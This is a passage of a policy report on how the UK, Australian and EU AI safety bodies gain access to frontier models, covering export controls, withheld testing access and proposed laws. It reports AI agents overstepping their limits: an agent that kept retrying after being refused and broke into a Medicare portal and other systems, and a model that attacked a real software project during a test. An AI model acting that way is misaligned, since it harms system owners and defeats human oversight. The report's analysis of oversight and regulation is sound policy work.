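Ministers and security agencies can use a finding even if the developer does nothing about it. The prime minister received the Zero Energy results before the institute published them on 1 December, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The day before publication, he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. The timing suggests the results may have influenced him, but does not prove it.

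Alongside the results, the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, advised organisations to disconnect systems from the internet if they do not need it, fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and take old systems offline if they cannot keep them secure. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the advice was not new, only more urgent. He also warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

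The public may learn less, because the developer decides what to include about outside tests in its system card. Outside testers may also need permission to publish their own account. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol because it drew on confidential information. A government institute's agreements with developers may also restrict what it can publish.

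### Who decides on release

The developer decides whether to release a model, except where a government has the power to stop it. GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September, 25 days before the UK institute published its findings on unsanctioned attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when the Zero Energy results came out. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version and the public version had stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests. OpenAI may have strengthened them partly because of the institute's findings, but it did not say so.

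Some delays have come from within OpenAI. According to court testimony in Not For Private Gain (2026), the company's safety and security committee twice formally asked for a release to be delayed, and its requests for more information delayed other releases. The public does not know which models these were or whether an outside tester's findings contributed to the delays.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most plausible case of an institute's finding stopping a release. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October launch because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links that decision to the kind of behaviour the UK institute had found in GPT-6 Astra. The institute may have warned OpenAI privately, but the published explanation is based on the company's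 own tests.

The US centre's tests seem to have had little to do with the export controls on Anthropic's models, and no institute's finding is publicly known to have stopped any other release. It may have happened in private, since a developer that drops or delays a model after a bad result has little reason to announce it.

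## When access was withheld from the UK institute

Developers withheld unreleased models from the UK institute in 2024, soon after the Bletchley summit, seemingly because they themselves were reluctant to give access. They did so again in 2026, when the US government played a large part in the decision.

### The dispute of 2024

In April 2024, less than six months after the summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not let the institute test their models before release. The summit's published statement had not bound them to give this access, but withholding it looked like breaking a promise.

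In May the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to report the developer's reasons. The government could do this without a new law, and naming developers would stop them from using the confidentiality of testing to hide a refusal. But the government depends on companies' goodwill, so it has a reason not to embarrass them.

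Access then improved. Haven found that by June 2024 Anthropic was sharing models before release, and OpenAI later did too. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, a minister told Parliament that the institute was "one of the only labs in the world" to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they released models, according to Westminster Brief. "Engaged with" may mean less than "tested", but the institute did test Mythos. About a week after the announcement, ministers warned in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) that the institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than earlier models.

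Ministers saw little need for a law while access was improving. In July 2025 an MP asked in a written question whether the government planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a directive under its export-control rules, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The directive barred the company from releasing its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone for about 18 days, probably because it had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign nationals, many of whom live in the United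 States.

Anthropic announced on 30 June that the US government had lifted the controls. Fable 5 could return to general release, but Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved American organisations, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. To end the dispute, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The US government, which could take a product off the market, gained the kind of access that Britain has to request.

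Four days after the directive, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. Westminster Brief reported that another speaker said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. A ban on supplying foreign nationals would appear to cover British testers. It is unclear whether they lost access, but they were running Mythos 5 by 25 July, when the incident on the institute's test system began.

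Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios relied on one unnamed source and called this the first such request before a release. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, also citing one source, reported that OpenAI agreed. OpenAI's executives then discussed the arrangement with journalists and said that the voluntary process Trump had ordered earlier that month did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products to a directive, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

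### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 with relaxed safeguards to approved members of Project Glasswing, a group it set up for selected organisations to use Mythos models to find and fix software flaws. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let the UK institute test the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had access.

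The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September that it lacked access. The Indian Express reported that the institute also said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. This matches Anthropic's launch announcement, which described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

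The reason access was withheld is less certain. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. This suggests the company was at least consulting the government about foreign access. It does not show whether the government asked Anthropic to exclude the institute or Anthropic chose to be cautious after June.

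According to TNW, the Financial Times described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. If Politico's 2024 report was right, it was only the first time since access had become routine.

Ministers avoided criticising Anthropic. At Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, asked about the withheld model. Andy Burnham's reply, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, covered AI's risks and benefits for national security but did not mention the model. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

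MPs were also having trouble getting a meeting with the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked to meet the institute's staff almost two months earlier, and that the date they eventually offered fell in a parliamentary recess. He asked for a response by 15 September. De Zoete's letter may have been that response. In it, he told Parliament which developer's model the institute had not received, which was close to what the 2024 committee had wanted.

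De Zoete wrote that the institute's relationships still let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This argument is reasonable for capability, because the leading companies tend to reach similar levels within months of each other, but it is much weaker for behaviour. In October, Anthropic published an analysis of the July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a UK test. Kumari reported that when the company replayed the test from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The institute would therefore have learned little about how Mythos 5.1 behaves from testing GPT-6 Astra.

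### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. The White House very probably made the request, since officials from both governments described it, but its date and exact wording are not public.

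Because the instruction's date is missing, it is unclear whether it could have led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House ordered companies in September to stop sharing models, and that this prompted the restriction. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so the instruction would have had to come on that day or earlier. Butcher's word "ordered" also suggests legal force, whereas Politico described a request.

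Defending the request, the American official told Politico that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it gave partners the models. This makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown flaws in American software produces a list of targets, and the US government may want to fix the flaws before any foreign government, even a friendly one, sees the list. The institute's test of GPT-6 Astra does not necessarily contradict the official's account, because American testers could have had it first.

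Asking the UK institute to wait for access can have the same effect as refusing it. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before launch and American testers test it first. If they need 20 days, the institute has time for little more than automated tests. If they need all 30, the institute gets the model on launch day, unless the developer postpones the release to give it time to test.

Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before Politico's report. The institute could test those models as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards on. It could not test Mythos 5.1 this way because that model was not on general sale.

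### A partial restoration

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Rozen writes in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* that American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, adds that Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes.

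The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". This is the strongest evidence that access had resumed. But Google makes Gemini, Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan did not list the other models, so his statement does not show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so they did not have to explain exactly what it had regained.

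Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It lasted longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had been supplying to American organisations for 40 days when the Telegraph's report appeared.

OpenAI continued to cooperate with the institute. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual safeguards. An ordinary customer could not have done this. The institute planned to run the same test on other companies' models. Anthropic worked with the institute on the review of the July incident, but that review concerned Mythos 5, which the institute already had access to.

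Narayan seemed to understand that the arrangement was fragile. He said a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The legislation he was preparing to announce that day would, according to Butcher, tighten the rules on when operators of critical infrastructure must report AI-related security breaches, but it would not make access more secure.

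### Why a developer's consent is not enough

An institute that wants to test a closed American model needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the US government's. The government can block access with export controls, as it did in June, or ask the developer to withhold it, as it did in September. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the partners that receive their most sensitive models. The White House calls the scheme voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute that.

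The threat of export controls makes a developer more likely to comply with an informal request from Washington. In the earlier invented example, a developer with an ordinary model gained $6 million by agreeing to a test. Suppose that helping the UK institute against Washington's wishes raises the chance of a shutdown like the one in June by five percentage points, and that a shutdown would cost $200 million. Agreeing to the test then adds $10 million in expected costs, which is more than the $6 million gain, so the developer refuses.

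In the original example, developers held back the models they thought most likely to fail. Pressure from a home government can make a developer hold back any model, including one it would be glad to have tested. A developer with something to hide can also use this pressure as an excuse, because outsiders can't tell whether the company or its government made the decision.

This problem largely doesn't apply to open-weight models. The Chinese government could stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, but it cannot stop the UK institute from testing them once they are public. By the autumn of 2026, Britain therefore had more dependable access to Chinese open-weight models than to the best models from the United States, its closest ally.

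Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expects access to get worse because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal counts against the strongest version of his prediction. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the UK institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, so Washington also loses a useful second opinion when it shuts the British out. But McBride is right that Britain cannot plan on access that another government can suspend without notice or a public reason.

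### Would a British access power have helped?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 case by arguing that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The most practical way to do this would be a condition of sale. Without having to give orders to anyone in California, Parliament could bar developers from offering a frontier model to British customers until British testers had used it for, say, four weeks. Medicine sales already work in much this way.

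Such a law would have been most useful against the September request, which had no known legal force. OpenAI could have told the White House that it had to submit its next model to the institute or lose its British customers. American testers could still have gone first while British customers waited. American companies would have lost sales in the meantime, which would have given Washington a reason to finish testing quickly.

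A condition of sale would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model to anyone in Britain. This gap may grow, since a condition of sale does not cover models that companies use internally but have not put on sale. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister on 29 November about the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. According to Inc. Russia, the institute warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and that some of these models may never go on sale.

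Parliament could pass a broader law requiring any developer that does business in Britain to submit its best models, whether or not it sells them there. In principle this would cover Mythos 5.1, but it would also make a direct conflict with American law more likely. If an American export control barred Anthropic from giving a model to foreigners and a British statute required it to do so, the company would have to break one of the two laws. It would almost certainly obey the American order and accept a British fine, because its headquarters and most of its staff are in the United States.

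A developer could also avoid the clash by leaving the British market or launching there late. Britain is only about 3% of the world economy, so a company might well give up British sales to stay on good terms with its own government. Butcher reports that the British government plans to use frontier AI to protect its own departments from cyberattacks. A ban on untested models could therefore deprive Britain of the best defensive tools as well as chatbots.

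Apple's dispute with Britain over encryption shows that this risk is real. British law lets ministers order technology companies to keep customers' data accessible to investigators. In early 2025, after press reports of such an order, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain. That August, after the American government intervened, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, though later press reports described a narrower order covering only British users.

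A dispute over police access to data ended better. American law used to prevent American companies from giving the content of customers' messages directly to British police, even when British law demanded it. In 2019 the two governments signed an agreement to lift this restriction for requests that meet agreed conditions. It took effect in 2022 and made Britain's legal power much more useful.

A similar agreement on AI testing could set how long American testers may go first and guarantee the institute some testing time before launch. An agreement between two allies about the order of testing would require much less of Trump than worldwide AI regulation, which he has dismissed as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. His administration showed in October that it will let British testers in when Britain asks.

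## Australia's institute: what monitoring, testing and sharing achieved without powers

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute two years after Britain's and, like Britain, gave it no powers over developers. Less than seven months later, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI was not required to tell the institute, and the government learned of the break-in twelve weeks later from an email to a public inbox.

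### A small office in the industry department

Ministers Ayres and Charlton announced on 25 November 2025 that the institute would evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks (*Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). The government set aside A$29.9 million for it in total, about a quarter of the UK institute's budget for a single year.

In its National AI Plan, published a week later, the government told the institute to "monitor, test and share information", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. In 2024 the government had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including a duty to test it. The plan instead left existing regulators to enforce existing laws, though the government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needed more regulation.

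Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department. Its *About us* page says it has its own technical specialists and also works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and CSIRO, its national science agency. The institute seems to have started slowly. Fraser (2026), writing on 22 July for an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, described the institute's general manager as recently appointed. The institute was therefore barely running at the time of the June break-in, and its lack of powers may not explain everything it failed to do.

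### Monitoring

The government wants the institute to monitor "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses an AI system, and "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built it.

The institute learns about downstream harms largely from agencies, regulators and businesses. Regulators also tell it about gaps they find in the law. The institute analyses this information and passes it to ministers and agencies, who can then change a rule or take a company to court. The institute can do much of this without legal powers, because people who have suffered harm usually have a reason to complain.

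Upstream risks are harder to monitor because the companies hold most of the evidence. The institute can read research papers and system cards, follow other institutes' results and ask developers questions. But developers decide what to publish and do not have to answer. They have the least reason to volunteer information about accidents during training and internal testing, when a new model's dangers may first appear.

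### Testing

The institute can test public models as any customer can. It is also well placed to run tests that British and American testers might not think of, such as whether a model gives sound advice on Australian law. The National AI Plan notes that AI has falsified and misused First Nations cultural material, and Australian testers are more likely to recognise such cases than testers in London.

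The tests the institute lists so far are joint exercises of the international network. Australia contributed to work on how countries test models, how AI performs in different languages, and whether agents leak data or help with fraud and cyberattacks. The language exercise took place in early 2025, before the institute existed, so Australia could take part without one. None of these exercises is an evaluation of a leading model like those the UK institute and the US centre publish.

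The institute has less to offer developers in return for access to unreleased models than its British counterpart does. Australia's economy is about half the size of Britain's, and its institute is new. A developer that already shares a model with American and British testers may also learn little from testing by a third government.

### Sharing

The institute shares its own research, other institutes' results and what regulators tell it. It advises ministers and agencies and publishes reports for researchers. The National AI Centre, a separate government body, turns the institute's findings into practical guidance for businesses.

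Its first publication was a study of AI agents that the department commissioned from Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*, the study covers agents that interact with other people's agents in three settings: under the governance of a single organisation, under governance shared by several organisations, and in an open environment such as the internet. In the study's assessment, no single organisation can fully see or control the resulting risks.

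That is useful advice for a company planning to use agents, but the company can ignore it. The larger problem is that the institute can share only what it knows. It can warn every government department in Australia within an hour, but only if someone has told it about the problem.

### Help from partners and regulators

The institute has tried to make up for its lack of powers through agreements with AI developers. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2026, and the institute says it works on AI safety and security under memorandums with "frontier AI labs". It does not name the labs or say whether they must share unreleased models. Developers cooperate voluntarily, as they do under the British and American agreements.

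On 25 May 2026 the British and Australian governments signed a memorandum between their institutes. Under it, the institutes share information on the capabilities of frontier models, work together on testing methods and research, and can exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026). The agreement is probably more useful to Australia than another testing team, because the UK institute has tested dozens of models and Australia can learn from that work without repeating it.

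But the British government did not promise to pass on the models themselves, and its agreements with developers may limit which results it can share. Britain's problems with access also affect Australia. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the UK institute. Any resulting delay in British testing would also have delayed what Britain could tell Australia.

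Australia's regulators do have legal powers to demand information. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission can compel a company to produce documents when it suspects a breach of competition or consumer law. The eSafety Commissioner can make online services report on how they protect their users, and the Information Commissioner can demand information when investigating a possible breach of privacy.

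The institute can help these regulators decide what to ask for and interpret the answers. It can't order them to use their powers, and confidentiality rules may limit what they can pass back to it. As in Britain, each regulator's powers cover only its own field. None of them is responsible for checking whether an unreleased model can break into a computer network, and they can't demand documents about an incident that nobody has noticed.

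### The break-in at the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine in Australia visited a portal that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*, the portal refused the agent access several times, but the agent kept trying and found a way in. It reached files that were not public and was able to write data to the internal server.

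Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the agent also accessed three other systems. The damage seems to have been small. The private files contained general Medicare data, and OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy.

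He was much less forgiving about how his government found out. The break-in happened on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered it in August. It told the government on 10 September, although the Guardian dated the notice to mid-September. The message went to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI had used AI to help write the message. The company apologised on 29 September and admitted that it should have responded better.

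OpenAI does not seem to have broken any law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A prosecution would also have been difficult, because Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to data applies to a person who intends to gain access and knows that they have no permission. OpenAI says the incident was unintentional, and a court cannot convict an AI agent.

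The data breach law did not help either, because it requires organisations to report serious leaks of personal information that they hold. In this case, a government agency held the data, the files apparently contained no personal details, and the company that knew about the break-in was the one whose agent had done it. OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report such an incident, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

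### Which powers would have helped

A legal duty to report incidents would have helped most, but it would not have removed the whole delay. The government heard about the break-in 84 days after it happened. OpenAI discovered it in August, so the company had known for 10 to 40 days before the government did. A duty to report within, say, 72 hours of discovery would have removed most of that time. It would not have shortened the first 44 to 74 days, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done.

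To shorten that earlier period, the law would also have to make developers monitor their agents and check the records. Otherwise, a reporting duty could give companies a reason not to look, as mandatory disclosure does in Matthews and Postlewaite's model of product testing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

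A power to demand information might also have revealed the incident sooner. After OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public in July, a regulator with that power could have ordered OpenAI to check whether its agents had also entered any Australian systems. The institute could have asked OpenAI to check, but OpenAI would have been free to ignore the request.

As with the other break-ins of 2026, compulsory testing before release would not have prevented this one, because OpenAI was running the agent internally. Accounts differ on whether the agent was in training or in an internal evaluation. Tests of an earlier model might have given the government a general warning that OpenAI's agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but could not have revealed that one of them was inside a Medicare server.

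The government could have avoided part of the problem without a new law. A voluntary agreement can provide a named contact at the institute, with a telephone number that someone answers at night, which would have been better than an inbox checked once a day. This would have saved hours or days once OpenAI had decided to report, but the company would still have made that decision in its own time.

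Better protection for the portal might have kept the agent out. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the Department of Home Affairs has ordered government systems to be checked by March 2027 for weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a weakness after someone detected it, and that AI has cut this to about ten hours. If he is right, a check every few years is too slow.

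### The rapid review

In September the government ordered a rapid review of the incident. The prime minister's department led it, and the institute took part alongside the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot check whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

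The government's summary made some of the recommendations sound firmer than they are. Albanese told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but Recommendation 3 is only that the government "consider" this. Recommendation 4 is that it explore protections for people and companies that report incidents or near misses promptly. Australia's existing "limited use" rules restrict how the government can use certain information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident, so that fear of punishment does not keep the company silent.

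Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider changes to criminal law. One option is an offence of failing to prevent harm, which would apply to a company that develops a harmful model and does not take reasonable steps to stop the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. A company can be guilty if an employee or agent pays a bribe on its behalf, even if its directors knew nothing, unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An AI version would address the argument, described by Burke, that someone did not know the system was dangerous.

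Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the law to go further and make AI company executives criminally liable, because he argues the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. His concern about fines is reasonable, but a regulator could also bar a company from selling in Australia, which would lose the company customers and might worry governments elsewhere. The review's proposed offence would apply to the company, and whether executives would also face charges is not settled.

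### The November plan

On the same day, Albanese announced that his government would legislate mandatory safety and security rules for frontier AI companies. No bill had passed by early December 2026, and the government plans to introduce one in 2027. It had set up an Office of AI in July to design the legislation, but the office's early brief concentrated on data centres' energy and water use and on copyright, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. The break-in seems to have made safety a much higher priority.

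The rules would apply to "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia". A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the institute would supply technical expertise. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, sets out the six proposed duties and many of the questions the government has yet to answer.

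| Proposed duty | What remains undefined |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | Which controls are good enough |
| Identify and manage serious risks | What makes a risk serious |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Who evaluates them, when, and with how much access |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | What counts as an incident, and how many hours or days a company has |
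| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | How much detail a company must publish |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Who updates them, and how soon companies must comply |

The first and fourth duties come closest to supplying what was missing in June, because together they could make a company monitor its agents during development and report quickly when one escapes. The third would give Australia a legal basis for testing a developer's models, which the UK institute still lacks. But if "independent evaluation" means only a few days with the finished product, a company could comply fully without revealing anything about the models it uses internally.

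It is also unclear who would do the evaluating. In the Reuters report carried by The Standard, Albanese gives the job to the regulator. In their joint statement, the ministers say only that the regulator would work with the institute. The institute could end up running the tests, checking tests that others run, or just advising. Running the tests would take far more staff than advising. Whether the same body should both test and punish is a separate question.

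The government has not defined a frontier AI company either. It could base the definition on the amount of computing that went into a model, the model's abilities or the company's revenue. A computing threshold has the weakness that the UK institute acknowledged, and a revenue threshold would miss a start-up with one dangerous model and few customers. The government has also not given a start date, or said how large the penalties would be or whether directors would have to pay them.

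The phrase "operate in Australia" may also leave a gap. OpenAI has Australian customers, so the rules could cover it. A foreign developer with no customers, staff or servers there might fall outside them, although its agents could reach the same government websites. When reporters asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

### The parliamentary committee

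A bipartisan parliamentary committee had been working on similar questions since August. It sent Albanese early advice in a letter on 12 October, and Piper Alderman found that each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in that letter. The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Kwon had already told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

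His support is understandable. A reporting duty would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, so the company would no longer be the only one to embarrass itself by admitting problems. Reporting is also much less burdensome than giving outsiders access to unreleased models, so the government will probably meet more resistance when it decides how much access evaluators get.

The committee's final report followed in late November with 46 recommendations (covered in Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, 24 November). The report is more detailed than the government's plan on who should carry out evaluations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee envisages embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" and more money for the institute. The recommendations do not change the law.

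Since nearly all frontier models are trained outside Australia, the committee suggests that companies could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. A test by the UK institute might then satisfy an Australian rule. This would spare companies from repeating the same test in several countries and could give the UK institute some leverage that British law does not provide. But if the US government again asked companies to withhold their models from British testers, Australia would have to accept a weaker evaluation, delay the model's sale or find another tester.

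The committee also proposes wider protection for companies that report incidents. If a company had to hand over information about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that information to penalise it, but they could still investigate independently and penalise it based on what they found. This should make companies less afraid to report. It may also lead to court disputes, because a company could claim that investigators would never have found the evidence without its report.

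The committee wants Australian agencies to get early access to models that companies train in Australia. The government has some bargaining power because Australia has plenty of land and renewable energy, and OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. Companies also want copyright rules that make it easier to train models in Australia, though the government has refused OpenAI and Anthropic an exemption. But a company that dislikes the terms can train its models elsewhere, and the agencies would then lose early access to them.

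The committee heard evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off Australia's access to advanced models, even those from close allies. It recommended stronger domestic AI capability, including support for adapting open-weight models.

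## Compulsory powers in the European Union, and how other national bodies compare

The European Union has the legal powers that the British, American and Australian institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents about the most capable models, test the models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. By early December, the only power it was publicly known to have used was the power to demand information.

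The EU's compulsory powers come from the EU AI Act of 2024. The Act regulates "providers", meaning companies that develop a model and put it on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered. A provider from outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it whom officials can contact.

### Which models face the strictest rules

Article 51 of the Act singles out general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". These are models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so that a failure could do serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Developers commonly estimate the total as

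C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion weights it would need 1.08 × 10^25 and the strict rules would apply.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations. The EU threshold therefore covers models far weaker than the best ones of 2026. Belfield accepts that regulating by ability would be more direct, but points out that developers often discover what a model can do only after training or release, whereas they know roughly how much compute they will use before they start.

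Under the Act, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable as those above it. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold, which may happen while the model is still in training.

A provider of one of these models must test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Open-weight models in this group are not exempt.

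### Getting documents and then the model

The Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act makes providers keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether a provider is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The provider "shall supply the information requested" (European Commission, *Article 91*). If lawyers reply for it, the provider is still responsible for any false or missing answer.

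The AI Office can test the model itself on either of two grounds, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The first is that the documents it requested were not enough to show whether the provider complies. The second is to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the office. In this second case, the office does not have to request documents first.

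Article 92 mentions access through an API and through other technical means, "including source code". It does not mention weights. The Commission filled in the details in July 2026 with a further set of rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Under these rules the Commission can ask for:

- the weights and the source code
- the computers that host the model
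- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees

The last item probably covers versions without safeguards, because developers' own staff use such versions for testing. The rules also deal with several problems that voluntary testers face. The Commission sets the deadline and can set a minimum connection speed, so a provider cannot slow a test down with rate limits. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of the testers' activity, which keeps the test questions private.

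On paper, this is much better access than any institute is publicly known to have had to a closed model. METR's staff at Anthropic have comparable access, but only because Anthropic invited them.

### Orders and fines

The Commission can require changes to a model if an evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's sale, or to withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. The provider may instead offer to reduce the risk itself, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

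Article 93 calls all of these measures requests. Officials cannot switch off a model themselves, so they rely on fines to enforce the requests. Ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to any provider with a turnover above €500 million. A provider can be fined for breaking the rules, withholding information, refusing access to the model or ignoring a requested measure.

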